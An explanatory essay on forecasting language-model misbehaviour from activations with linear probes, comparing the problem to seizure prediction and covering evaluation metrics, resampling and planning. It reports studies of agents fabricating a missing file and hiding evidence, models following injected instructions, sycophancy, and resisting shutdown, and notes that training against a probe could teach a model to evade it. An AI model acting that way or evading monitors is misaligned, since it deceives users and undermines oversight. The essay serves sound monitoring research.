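# Forecasting a language model's misbehaviour from its internal states before it is emitted

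## Warning before an output versus detecting it afterwards

Companies that run language models use monitors to catch false, dangerous or misleading output. Most monitors check the text, but an activation monitor checks the numbers that the model computes slightly before it writes each piece of text. It might therefore raise an alarm before the model has written anything wrong.

Activation probes already form the bottom layer, "Layer 0", of the internal monitoring system described in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), and Google runs them on its Gemini models. It is less clear whether their alarms come early enough to count as forecasts. An alarm ten words before a lie is much more useful than one ten words after it, but the usual test scores do not distinguish between the two.

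### From text to alarm

Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of "So long and thanks for", after which the model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and less to the rest. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 such rounds, and the software can halt between any two of them.

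In each round, the text passes through between a dozen and a hundred or so layers. At every layer, the model computes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for every token, called an activation or hidden state. The vector for a token draws on that token and earlier ones, never on later ones (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025 textbook draft). This property matters most for forecasting, because a monitor that reads the vector has no access to later tokens. Activations carry rich information about the model's computations, but people cannot interpret the raw numbers by looking at them, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

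A probe is a small classifier that extracts one property from these numbers. The simplest version is linear. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, write it as

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Take a toy activation of three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), with weights (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.5. Multiplying number by number and adding up gives 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. To find the weights, developers collect activations from texts that people or other models have labelled good or bad, and adjust w and b until bad cases score high and good ones low.

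The operator chooses a threshold, say 0.7, and the monitor raises its first alarm at the first token whose score reaches it. This monitoring adds little to the cost of running the model, because the model has to compute the activations anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) put the cost of their probes at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of a language model doing the same job. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from a security laboratory at Ant Group, describes a probe that scores every token for both unsafe and invented content and adds less than 0.5% to the cost of serving the model.

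The Gemini probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks in what the user types. Forecasting what the model will write is a different task, since a model may refuse a harmful request. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) assembled a dataset with 18,768 responses to harmful prompts, of which 6,091 were harmless. Another 160 responses were harmful although the prompt was innocent. Predicting a harmful output whenever the prompt was harmful, and a harmless one otherwise, would have been wrong in all of these cases.

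### Three jobs for a monitor

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) separates three jobs a monitor can do. *Response classification* gives one verdict on a finished response. *Failure detection* raises an alarm once the misbehaviour is under way. *Early warning* raises the alarm before the onset, which is the first token of the misbehaviour.

Suppose a model writes a 1,000-token response at 50 tokens a second, and the misbehaviour starts at token 400. Three monitors raise their first alarms at tokens 150, 390 and 450. They are equally good as classifiers of the finished response, because each has flagged a bad response.

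The alarm at token 450 is a detection, because the model has already written 51 tokens of misbehaviour. If the text goes straight to a screen, the user has had a second to start reading. The alarm still has some value, because the software can cut off the remaining 550 tokens.

The alarm at token 390 is an early warning with a lead time of ten tokens, or a fifth of a second. That is more than enough time if the software checks every token before releasing it. If the software releases text in blocks of 50 tokens, or the operator plans to call a person, the warning comes too late to use. The intervention time is the minimum gap an operator needs between alarm and event, and a warning with a shorter lead time is in practice a detection.

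The alarm at token 150 has the longest lead time of the three, 250 tokens or five seconds, but it is the hardest to accept as a real prediction. A monitor that fires at random will also sometimes fire before an onset, and it will do so more often when the harmless stretch is longer. The operator therefore has to state beforehand how long an alarm remains valid. If the intervention time is 20 tokens and the misbehaviour must begin within the 300 tokens after that (the occurrence period), the alarm at token 150 predicts an onset between tokens 170 and 470, and it is correct. If the occurrence period is only 100 tokens, the prediction expires at token 270 and the same alarm is false. Researchers trying to predict epileptic seizures introduced both quantities for the same reason.

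### Deceptive, unsafe and fabricated output

All of this assumes that the misbehaviour has a first token. How far that holds depends on the misbehaviour.

*Fabricated* output states a specific fact, such as a name, date or citation, that has no basis in reality. This type comes closest to having a clear first token. Obeso and colleagues chose to work on invented names, dates and citations because these occupy a definite run of tokens, whereas a false claim may only become false when the sentence is complete. The exact starting point can still be unclear. If a biography invents a birth year and says "born in 2002", the error may lie only in the final token, "02", and everything before it would also fit a true statement. Deciding whether an item is invented is harder than locating it. When a person rechecked 50 of the team's machine-made labels, 84% matched.

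*Unsafe* output is content that harms someone or helps someone do harm, and that the provider's rules therefore forbid. A user might ask for an email that will trick bank customers into giving up their passwords. The model opens with a few remarks about clear subject lines, moves on to creating urgency, and then writes the email. The response becomes unsafe at some point, but careful readers could disagree about where by a hundred tokens. Li, Sheng and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to label individual harmful words. They compared the word probabilities of a safety-trained model with those of an uncensored version, and they asked a strong language model to point out the harmful words, but they considered neither set of labels reasonable. They settled for judging whole sentences and marking every noun, verb and adjective in the harmful ones. The "first harmful token" in their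 data is therefore largely a convention, defined as the first of these marked words in the first harmful sentence.

*Deceptive* output gives the user a false picture of what the model has done or what information it has. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies it in agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a file system. In one setting, the task depends on a file that does not exist. An honest agent reports the problem, while a deceptive one creates a file with made-up contents and carries on as if it had found the original. This kind of deception has a fairly natural first step, but no natural first token. Li, Guo and colleagues therefore use the step at which the agent first does something that reveals whether the run will be honest or deceptive. Lead times for agents are better counted in steps, since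 a single step can contain hundreds of tokens.

The made-up file is a fabrication, but it also counts as deception because the agent had already seen evidence that the real file was missing and hid it. A wrong birth year in a biography may not involve hiding anything.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Almost every claim about a monitor involves four numbers. Suppose a monitor watches 1,000 responses, of which 20 contain misbehaviour. It raises an alarm on 16 of those 20 and on 49 of the other 980.

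| Measure | Meaning | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | share of bad responses with an alarm | 16 of 20 = 80% |
| False-alarm rate | share of good responses with an alarm | 49 of 980 = 5% |
| Positive predictive value | share of alarms that are right | 16 of 65 = 25% |

Three out of four alarms are wrong, even though the monitor flags only 5% of good responses, because good responses are so common that 5% of them outnumber the bad ones. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains that a diagnostic test's sensitivity and false-alarm rate are usually treated as stable, while its positive predictive value changes with how common the condition is. This matters when reading the literature because researchers often build test sets that are half misbehaviour. Li, Guo and colleagues, for example, test on 250 honest and 250 deceptive runs. On such a set, the monitor in the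 table would have a positive predictive value of 94%.

The fourth number, AUROC, does not depend on a threshold. *Calibrating multiplex serology for Helicobacter pylori*, a study of blood tests for a stomach bacterium, defines it as the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores above a randomly chosen good one. If two bad responses score 0.9 and 0.6, and three good ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the bad response scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (all but 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

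AUROC is popular because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but an operator has to run the monitor at one, normally one that keeps false alarms rare. At that threshold, a monitor with a high AUROC may catch fewer cases than one might expect. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports monitors with AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 on two benchmarks. With thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the first caught 64% of the cases and the second, despite its lower AUROC, caught 72%.

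The four numbers, as defined here, do not depend on when an alarm is raised. If the monitor raised 6 of its 16 correct alarms before the onset of the bad behaviour and 10 after it, its sensitivity as a classifier would still be 80%, but its sensitivity as an early-warning system would be 6 out of 20, or 30%. The predictive value would also fall. An alarm that sounds while the text still looks fine would be one of 55, of which 6 are genuine warnings and 49 are false. Misbehaviour would follow in 11% of these cases, and an operator would need that figure to decide how to respond.

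### What a warning makes possible

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop generating. Li, Sheng and colleagues note that a provider that checks only finished responses must either risk showing users harmful text before withdrawing it or make every user wait for the check. Detecting harmful text partway through a response shortens the user's exposure to it, and a warning before the text is emitted could prevent that exposure. If the alarm comes before the first token, the system can also look up sources before answering, according to *Detection Without Correction* (2026), a study of probes for invented facts.

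Stopping leaves the user with nothing, so an operator may prefer to resample, going back to an earlier point and drawing a different continuation. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes three versions for a model that reasons in steps. When the probe fires, the system can add an instruction to recheck the work, regenerate the previous step, or sample several candidates for the next step and keep the one whose activations look least like an error. Regenerating the previous step is a repair, since it assumes the mistake has already been made. Choosing among candidates can keep an error out of the text, but it requires several extra runs of the model each time the probe fires.

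Steering adds a fixed vector to the model's activations while it writes, in a direction that earlier data associate with good behaviour. The evidence that this works is mixed. Li, Guo and colleagues steered runs that their detector had flagged and turned 56% of a selected set of deceptive runs into honest ones. *Detection Without Correction* reports that steering with its probes failed in all seven models tested. A direction that predicts an error does not necessarily cause it, so steering along that direction may fail to prevent the error even when the detector is accurate.

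Finally, an alarm can trigger human review as well as automated safeguards, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body. At 50 tokens a second, a lead time of 250 tokens gives a reviewer only five seconds, which is too short to read, think and intervene. But the software can pause the model at the alarm and resume an hour later, with no loss except the user's wait. This pause may be far more useful for an agent about to delete files or send an email than any cut-off in a chat window, because detecting the problem after the email is sent only allows for clean-up.

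Two questions remain. The first is whether activations can give such warnings often enough and far enough ahead to act on. The second is how to tell whether a monitor does this, since one that only reacts quickly once misbehaviour has begun, or raises alarms at random, can also produce impressive figures. Neurologists faced both questions when they tried to forecast seizures from brain recordings, and they struggled with the second for decades.

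## What happened in seizure prediction

Epilepsy is a brain disorder that causes recurrent seizures, episodes of abnormal brain activity that can bring strange behaviour, odd sensations or a loss of awareness. It affects more than 50 million people, and drugs fail to control seizures in almost a third of them, according to *EEG epilepsy seizure prediction* by Batista, Pinto and colleagues (2024). A few minutes' notice would let a patient get off a ladder or take fast-acting medicine. But seizures are very rare, taking up less than 0.1% of most patients' lifetimes, according to Mormann and Andrzejak's commentary *Seizure prediction* (2016).

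Researchers look for warning signs of a seizure in the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity made with electrodes on the scalp or, for a cleaner signal, inside the skull. Neurologists divide the recording into the seizure, the recovery after it, the quiet stretch between seizures, and a "preictal" (pre-seizure) period, when the process leading to the next seizure has supposedly already begun.

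Prediction depends on this pre-seizure state, which Kuhlmann, Lehnertz and colleagues (2018), in *Seizure prediction — ready for a new era*, call unproven but implied by the fact that some seizures can be predicted. Five years later, Andrzejak, Zaveri and colleagues (2023), in *Seizure forecasting*, wrote that the field still had no definition of it. The state's length seems to differ between patients and even between two seizures in the same patient, so Batista and colleagues tried every length from 10 to 55 minutes in five-minute steps. Anyone who trains a probe to warn of misbehaviour early similarly assumes that the activations differ in some consistent way before the misbehaviour starts.

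### Early successes that did not hold up

For almost 40 years, neuroscientists thought that seizures began abruptly, a few seconds before the visible attack. *Prediction of epileptic seizures* (2002), a review in *The Lancet Neurology*, described mounting evidence that seizures develop over minutes to hours and predicted that implantable warning devices would follow.

Much of that evidence came from early studies with short recordings, typically at most two weeks of EEG and a handful of seizures per patient. Researchers often selected the stretches before seizures and some quiet stretches, then looked for a feature of the signal that separated the two. When Maiwald and colleagues (2004) compiled a table of published methods, half had a sensitivity but no false-alarm rate. Sensitivity alone doesn't show that a method works, because an alarm that is always on catches every seizure. Each team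 had also used different recordings, so nobody could rank the methods.

In *Seizure prediction* (2006, usually cited by its 2007 print date), Mormann, Andrzejak and colleagues found that most studies from the 1990s and around 2000 had reported promising results that newer evaluations could not reproduce. They concluded that the literature did not settle whether an algorithm could predict seizures in real time. According to Kuhlmann and colleagues, the methods behind the earlier above-chance results were fundamentally flawed, and later rigorous tests found no prediction better than chance.

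The review's minimum requirements for future studies indicate what had gone wrong in earlier ones. Researchers should use unselected, continuous recordings. They should report both sensitivity and specificity (the share of harmless periods without an alarm), test both statistically, and disclose whether they tested the algorithm on the data they had used to tune it.

Testing an algorithm on selected hours of recording can hide how often it would raise false alarms in daily use. Suppose a team compares ten hours before seizures with ten quiet hours, and its algorithm raises a false alarm in only one of the quiet hours. On a continuous recording, that rate means 2.4 false alarms a day. A patient with one seizure every ten days would get 24 false alarms for each seizure. The true figure could be worse if the quiet hours all came from calm afternoons, because the test would not have covered sleep,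 exercise or a loose electrode. Kuhlmann and colleagues found the same pattern in later studies, where those using short or selected data generally reported higher sensitivity and fewer false alarms than those using larger datasets.

### Shared recordings and public contests

Over the following decade, researchers built shared databases of recordings lasting many days, so they no longer had the excuse of lacking suitable data. They also agreed, in principle, that a prediction must state an intervention time and an occurrence period, and must beat a predictor that raises alarms at random.

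Public contests went further by hiding the answers to the test data. The first two, in 2007 and 2009, used continuous recordings from three patients. Fewer than ten entrants took part, and none beat chance.

The 2014 contest ran on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, and attracted far more people. In *Crowdsourcing reproducible seizure forecasting in human and canine epilepsy*, Brinkmann, Wagenaar and colleagues (2016) attributed the field's slow progress to a lack of open, long recordings with enough seizures. The contest supplied such recordings, partly by including dogs with epilepsy. Entrants had to sort ten-minute clips into pre-seizure and quiet ones. The best entry reached an AUROC of 0.84 and lost only 8% of its performance on a much larger dataset. A 2016 contest used 1,139 seizures from three patients whose seizures had been hard to predict with earlier methods, and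 the winner scored 0.81.

These scores are real progress, since the entrants could not see the answers. But classifying clips is easier than monitoring a patient continuously. An AUROC of 0.81 on ten-minute clips doesn't show how many false alarms a device would raise in an ordinary week, and Kuhlmann and colleagues criticise the contests for this reason. The two contests with continuous recordings produced no successful entry, but they also had far fewer entrants, so the format may not fully explain the result.

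Another problem is that when many algorithms are entered, some can pass a test by luck. *Prediction of Seizure Recurrence. A Note of Caution* reports more than 10,000 algorithms from 478 teams in a contest with three patients. If 10,000 useless algorithms each had a 5% chance of passing, about 500 would pass. Lehnertz, who co-wrote the 2007 review, criticises this approach in *Seizure prediction – is the future multimodal?*: "try sufficiently many and one will be significant". The 2016 analysis did correct for the number of comparisons, and it found no single best algorithm for any patient, only groups of algorithms that did better than other groups.

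The most convincing evidence that seizures can be predicted came from a trial outside the contests, in which an implanted warning device predicted seizures in real time better than chance in nine people.

### Seizure cycles and the move to probabilities

Between seizures, an epileptic brain produces brief abnormal discharges. Their rate rises and falls over the day and over much longer cycles, most commonly of 20 to 30 days, as Kwon reported in *Long term brain rhythms offer possibility of predicting seizures*. Seizures tend to come while the rate is rising. Implants that record for months or years revealed the longer cycles, which two weeks of recording in hospital could not. According to Andrzejak and colleagues, researchers have confirmed these multi-day cycles in a group of 222 patients, and the cycles' link to seizures appears about as strong as the daily cycle's.

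This led many researchers to stop looking for a brain state minutes before the seizure and start estimating which days carried a high risk. These forecasts give the probability of a seizure, such as 30% in the next 24 hours, and the patient decides what to do.

Probability forecasts need a different measure, the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each forecast and the outcome (1 for a seizure, 0 for none). A forecast of 0.3 scores 0.49 if a seizure follows and 0.09 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The Brier *skill* score compares this average with that of an uninformed forecast. A skill score of 1 is perfect, 0 means no improvement and a negative number means the forecast did worse.

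No single probability forecast can be shown to be wrong. The epilepsy specialist Michael Privitera, quoted by MDedge, argues that when a system reports a raised risk and no seizure follows, the risk may still have been raised. That is a fair point, but a bad forecaster could use it as an excuse. Forecasters can be checked by collecting many forecasts and seeing whether, for example, seizures occur on about 30% of the days given a 30% risk.

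Forecasts based on cycles did worse in a later test that used only past data. In a retrospective study that Andrzejak and colleagues cite, 24-hour forecasts improved on chance in 66% of patients. But to find a slow cycle in noisy daily counts, researchers usually smooth each day's count using the days before and after it, and a device forecasting in real time does not have the later counts. *Seizure forecasting with epilepsy cycles* (2026) tested forecasts in 18 patients using past data only. For hourly forecasts, the median area under the curve fell from 0.76 to 0.63, and the time patients spent under a warning rose from 35% to 60%. The daily forecasts did not beat chance in any patient. The cycles may still be real, but a patient's current position in the cycle is much harder to identify at the time than afterwards.

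Elaborate models can also fail to beat simple ones. Chang and Goldenholz (2026) tested 24-hour forecasts from electronic seizure diaries on 36 patients. No model did significantly better than a simple moving average, which they call the Napkin method.

### Prediction and forecasting on the same patients

Costa, Teixeira and Pinto (2024) compared the two approaches in *Comparison between epileptic seizure prediction and forecasting based on machine learning*, using scalp recordings from 40 patients. They trained a classifier on each patient's first three seizures and tested it on the remaining 104. The classifier labelled every five-second window as pre-seizure or quiet, and the share of recent windows labelled pre-seizure gave a smooth score between 0 and 1.

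Up to this point, both approaches were the same. The *prediction* version raised an alarm when the score passed 0.7, then raised no more for the intervention time plus the occurrence period. The *forecasting* version displayed "high risk" for as long as the score was above 0.7, and a seizure counted as correctly forecast if the display showed high risk at any time in the occurrence period.

| Classifier | Seizures caught: prediction | Seizures caught: forecasting | Patients above chance: prediction | Patients above chance: forecasting |
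|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 13% | 28% | 5 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Support vector machines | 13% | 32% | 7 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Small neural networks | 12% | 22% | 8 of 40 | 10 of 40 |

Forecasting more than doubled the sensitivity of logistic regression, which uses the same formula as a linear probe. Costa and colleagues attribute the gain to the scoring; the classifier was no better. Suppose a seizure starts at 12:00, the intervention time is 10 minutes and the occurrence period is 30 minutes. A correct alarm has to come between 11:20 and 11:50. If the score passes 0.7 at 11:15 and stays above it, the prediction version raises its one alarm five minutes too early and cannot raise another until 11:55. This counts as both a missed seizure and a false alarm. The forecasting version shows high risk throughout and counts as a success.

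A patient might reasonably prefer the second display, and the rule that counts the 11:15 alarm as a failure seems harsh. But the probabilities were hardly informative. The Brier skill scores were 0.01, −0.01 and −0.04, so one classifier barely improved on a shuffled forecast and two did slightly worse. The abstract reports a rise of up to 300% in the number of patients whose forecasts beat chance, but that figure compares 5 patients who passed a test of sensitivity with 20 who passed a separate test of the Brier score. When the same test is used for both, the number rises from 5 to 15.

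Other design choices can matter as much. Batista and colleagues ran a similar procedure on 37 patients from the same database. Their standard version, which also used support vector machines, beat chance in 49% of patients, while the corresponding predictor in the table did so in 17.5%. Among other differences, they set the alarm threshold at 0.5 instead of 0.7 and the intervention time at 5 minutes instead of 10.

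So many free choices make it hard to tell how good seizure prediction has become. *Automated algorithms for seizure forecast*, a meta-analysis, reports a mean AUROC of 0.71, but its studies differ so much that the average means little. *SeFEF* (2025), which proposes a common evaluation framework, reports that researchers still lack standard protocols, 18 years after the review that called for them. In *Seizure forecasting* (2026), the most recent assessment, Karoly, Stirling and colleagues are "cautiously optimistic". They consider it established that seizure risk follows patterns specific to each patient, but prospective real-world tests and regulatory approval remain rare.

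### What carries over to language models

A monitor for a language model also has to run continuously, and misbehaviour is probably rare when a well-trained model serves ordinary users. A test set of blatant failures and a few bland answers would repeat the mistake of the early EEG studies. The harmless examples should include difficult cases from real use, such as a thriller in which a character plans a poisoning, or an agent that finds a file missing and honestly reports it.

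False alarms cause problems both in seizure prediction and in forecasting a language model's misbehaviour. Costa and colleagues describe how false alarms first stress patients and then lead them to ignore the device. A reviewer who has dismissed fifty alarms about a language model will likely dismiss the next one too. How many false alarms are tolerable depends on the response to each alarm. Far more are tolerable when the response is to resample the model's output than when it is a human review. Karoly and colleagues likewise argue that a forecast's performance has to be judged against its intended use.

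The Napkin method also has a counterpart for language models, which is to guess from the prompt alone. Some prompts are much riskier than others, so a monitor could look impressive merely by recognising the risky ones. A developer should check whether the activations during the response add anything to that guess.

In other respects, the developer of an activation monitor has a much easier job than the neurologist. The scalp recordings in these studies came from 19 electrodes, while a developer can read every activation in the model, so there is no doubt about whether the sensors were in the right place. Even with this access, the developer can't fully predict the output, because chance affects each token. But the software can hold back text while it checks, which a neurologist can't do with brain activity.

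A developer can also sample thousands of bad responses from a language model in the time it takes to record one patient's seizures, but these failures may not resemble the ones that occur in normal use. Hospital recordings of epilepsy have the same problem, because doctors withdraw medication and deprive patients of sleep to provoke seizures. Costa and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their data.

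Brains change too, but the developer's job is harder because a company may retrain its model every few weeks, and each round can shift the activations that the probe reads. If the training also penalizes the model whenever the probe raises an alarm, the model could learn to misbehave in ways that the probe misses, and test results from before the training would no longer apply.

The largest advantage developers have over neurologists is that they can rerun a model from the same point. A neurologist who sees a raised risk at noon and no seizure by evening cannot find out whether the forecast was wrong or the patient was lucky. A developer can take the first 150 tokens of a response, sample 100 continuations and count how many contain misbehaviour. If 30 do, the risk at token 150 was about 30%, and a probe that estimated it at 30% was right, even if the response the user received was harmless.

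## How much of the later output is already settled

Rerunning a model 100 times from the same partial response shows how predictable the outcome was at that point. If all 100 continuations end in misbehaviour, the outcome was already settled, and a monitor could in principle have predicted it. If only some do, no monitor can predict which continuation the user will receive.

### Measuring risk by resampling

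The uncertainty comes from the random draw of each token, since one draw can change everything after it. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and at 0 it always picks the most likely token. The prompt therefore settles the entire response at 0, but finding out the response still requires running the model.

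Resampling means cutting a response partway through and rerunning the model many times from the text before the cut (the prefix). The share of continuations that contain the misbehaviour estimates the risk from that prefix. The estimate's typical error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true risk and n is the number of continuations. For a risk of 30%, the error is about 14 percentage points with 10 continuations and about 5 with 100.

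Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, resampled four reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Qwen3-14B, gpt-oss-20b and QwQ-32B. They tested six behaviours. Three came from multiple-choice questions, where one option was to take a smaller reward sooner, to pursue wealth, or to resist being shut down. The other three involved free writing:

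- *Refusal*: the model receives a harmful request and either refuses or helps.
- *Prompt injection*: the data that the model is working on contains an extra instruction, which the model may or may not follow.
- *Sycophancy*: a forum user describes a dispute in which other users thought the poster was in the wrong, and the model may side with the poster anyway.

Kortukov and colleagues first sampled ten responses to each prompt at temperature 1. Depending on the model and the behaviour, between 23% and 88% of prompts produced the behaviour in some responses but not in others. The true share is probably higher, because a prompt with a 5% risk of misbehaviour still gives ten harmless responses 60% of the time. For the remaining prompts, the outcome was more or less settled before the model wrote anything.

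They then cut each response after every sentence and drew at least ten continuations from each cut. Some trivial, harmless-looking differences in wording affected what followed. For one harmful request, DeepSeek went on to help in 70% of continuations when its reasoning opened with "Okay, so I need to", and in 40% when it opened with "Alright, so I need to".

The risk can also stop changing long before the text ends. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) cuts a long solution to a maths problem at successive points and samples 16 completions from each. In the first quarter of the text, the model repeatedly set up a calculation, made a mistake and corrected it, and the chance of a correct final answer varied between 62% and 100%. After that it stayed at 100%. Many later tokens were still uncertain, but only because several wordings would have worked equally well. Uncertainty about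 the next token is therefore a poor guide to uncertainty about the outcome.

### When the outcome is settled

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, put a number on how much is settled at a given moment. They studied agents that come across a prompt injection while handling tasks such as banking or travel bookings. They reran each agent several times from the step at which it first read the injection, and calculated

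V = Var(p) / (r(1 − r))

where p is the risk in each situation, Var(p) is how much that risk varies between situations, and r is the average risk. V is the share of the variation in outcomes that is settled at that step. It equals 1 if the agent always obeys the injection in some situations and never in the rest. It equals 0 if every situation carries the same risk.

For the model Qwen3-8B, V was 0.91 when the agent acted without a chain of thought and 0.62 when it wrote one. Jia and colleagues then cut the reasoning partway through and resampled from there. On the banking tasks, the settled share rose from 0.66 before the reasoning to 0.78 after 30% of it, 0.84 after half and 0.87 after 70%. A monitor that waits for some of the reasoning can therefore make a better forecast, but with less lead time. The pattern varies between models, and V was only 0.52 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash even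 with reasoning switched off.

Refusals seem to be settled earlier. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found that a probe could sometimes read a model's choice to use a tool before its first reasoning token. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, then tested four reasoning models on harmful and harmless requests. A linear probe on the activation of the first reasoning token predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. That token's identity was nearly useless as a predictor. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply at the end.

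Ri and colleagues also cut the reasoning at various points and sampled eight final answers from each cut. After 20% of the reasoning, the answers already agreed about as closely as if 6% of them went against the majority. Most passages in which the text wavered between refusing and helping did not change the outcome. About 74% of these passages came when at least 95% of the sampled answers already agreed on whether to refuse or help.

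If the model answers immediately after its reasoning is cut off, consistent answers show only what it would do if it stopped reasoning there. Further reasoning might still have changed the outcome. A separate comparison suggests that this happens, but not often. Switching reasoning on or off left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of request.

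The results can be consistent with the many mixed prompts that Kortukov and colleagues found, because whether a model will refuse can be undecided before the first token and settled a fifth of the way through the reasoning. A probe can also achieve a high AUROC across many prompts by identifying which requests a model usually refuses, even if it cannot tell apart two responses to the same prompt.

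### Predicting behaviour from activations

Resampling is too slow for a live monitor because it requires dozens to hundreds of fresh responses for each input, according to *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026). Kortukov and colleagues therefore tested whether a probe could estimate the same risk from a single activation. They recorded the activation at the end of every sentence, at one layer around the middle of the model or later, and trained a linear probe to predict the share of continuations that showed the behaviour. They trained the probe on 100 prompts and tested it on another 100.

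A forecast counted as accurate if the predicted risk and the measured risk fell on the same side of 50%. By this standard, accuracy ranged from 64% to 91% across the 24 combinations of model and behaviour, and exceeded 70% in 20 of them. The predicted risk was typically off by 20 to 30 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions and by 10 to 20 on the free-form tasks. Part of that error comes from measuring the risk with ten continuations, since even a perfect forecast of a 50% risk would differ from the measured risk by 12 points on average.

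These figures show that activations carry information about later behaviour, but they are weaker evidence of early warning than they appear, because the test included sentences from the final answer, where the behaviour may already be visible. Accuracy is also hard to judge when one outcome dominates. In a later test, gpt-oss-20b chose the wealth-seeking option in only 7.7% of its ordinary responses, so always guessing "no" would be right about nine times in ten. The average error is more reassuring, because in every combination it was lower for the probes than for a constant guess of the average risk.

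For anyone building a monitor, the most useful result compares two ways of training the probe. Developers often train probes on finished answers, some with the behaviour and some without. Such a probe learns *detection features*, activation patterns that show the behaviour is present in the text. Kortukov and colleagues trained one probe this way and another on sentences from the whole response, including the reasoning, so that it could learn *prediction features*, patterns that show where the response is heading. The two probes did about equally well on the final answers, but the detection probe was much worse earlier in the reasoning, and the gap narrowed only towards the end.

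Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models represent present and future behaviour differently. They may be right, but the detection probe was also never trained on activations from a chain of thought, so unfamiliar text could explain some of its failure. Either way, a high score on finished responses does not show that a probe can forecast behaviour.

The researchers also used the predictions to control the models. At each step, a model wrote ten candidate sentences, and the program kept the one for which a small nonlinear probe predicted the lowest risk. DeepSeek's rate of sycophantic verdicts fell from 70% to 14%, but Qwen3-14B's rate of following injected instructions fell only from 79% to 73%. Choosing sentences by random scores would not have changed these rates, so the probe's scores carried some information about risk.

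### Signs of planning

An activation can carry information about text that does not exist yet, because a model often cannot choose the next token well without some information about later ones. The choice between "a" and "an", for example, depends on the following word. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) tested for such information with a probe that read the activation just before the article. At the best layers, the probe's top five guesses included the word after the article about 90% of the time. The method goes back to *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which predicted later tokens from a single activation of an older model, GPT-J-6B, with over 48% accuracy at some layers.

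Rhyme makes it possible to test whether a model plans further ahead. If the first line of a couplet ends in "fright", a model could choose "night" before it starts the second line, or it could look for a rhyme only when it reaches the end. Researchers found signs that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses the rhyme in advance. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) developed simpler tests for such planning.

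Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for rhyme planning in three families of models. In the larger models, a probe could predict the coming rhyme about eight tokens ahead from the activation at the line break. They then replaced that activation with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the second line to the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, although the probe could predict the rhyme there too. Those two models relied on the last word of the first line throughout.

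A probe can detect information that the model does not use at that point. This matters if the developer wants to change the output by editing the activation, but a warning only needs a reliable signal. *Before the Choice* (2026) lists several reasons why a probe might succeed. The model may have already computed what comes next, the activation may represent the present situation from which the later output follows, or the probe may have learned the connection from its training data. The last is the riskiest for a monitor, because the connection may not hold for new prompts.

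Ordinary text is much less predictable than rhyme. When Ma and Rui repeated the probing on a general collection of writing, the probes did no better at eight tokens ahead than guesses based on word frequency. But a monitor only has to predict the kind of response, such as a refusal, and not its exact words. Dong and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Kortukov and colleagues, found that activations from the prompt alone encode broad features of the response, such as its length and the model's confidence.

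### The ceiling on accuracy

Even a perfect forecaster has a limited AUROC, because part of the outcome is still undecided. Suppose a developer has 1,000 prefixes and draws one continuation from each. Half of the prefixes lead to misbehaviour 30% of the time, and the other half 10% of the time. A perfect forecaster gives each prefix its true risk.

| True risk | Prefixes | Misbehaviour follows | No misbehaviour |
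|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 500 | 150 | 350 |
| 10% | 500 | 50 | 450 |

The AUROC compares each of the 200 bad cases with each of the 800 good ones, which makes 160,000 pairs. The bad case scores higher in 150 × 450 = 67,500 pairs and lower in 50 × 350 = 17,500. The other 75,000 are ties, which count half. The AUROC is therefore (67,500 + 37,500)/160,000, or about 0.66. No monitor could do better on these prefixes, though many readers would dismiss one with that score. A reported 0.9 would be a reason to look for a mistake in the test.

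The highest AUROC a forecast can reach depends on how the risks are spread. In *Risk prediction for individual patients*, van Dalen (2026) simulated 100,000 patients whose risk scores were exactly right. The AUROC was 0.67 when most risks lay near the middle of the range, 0.83 when they were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and 0.93 when most lay close to 0 or 100%.

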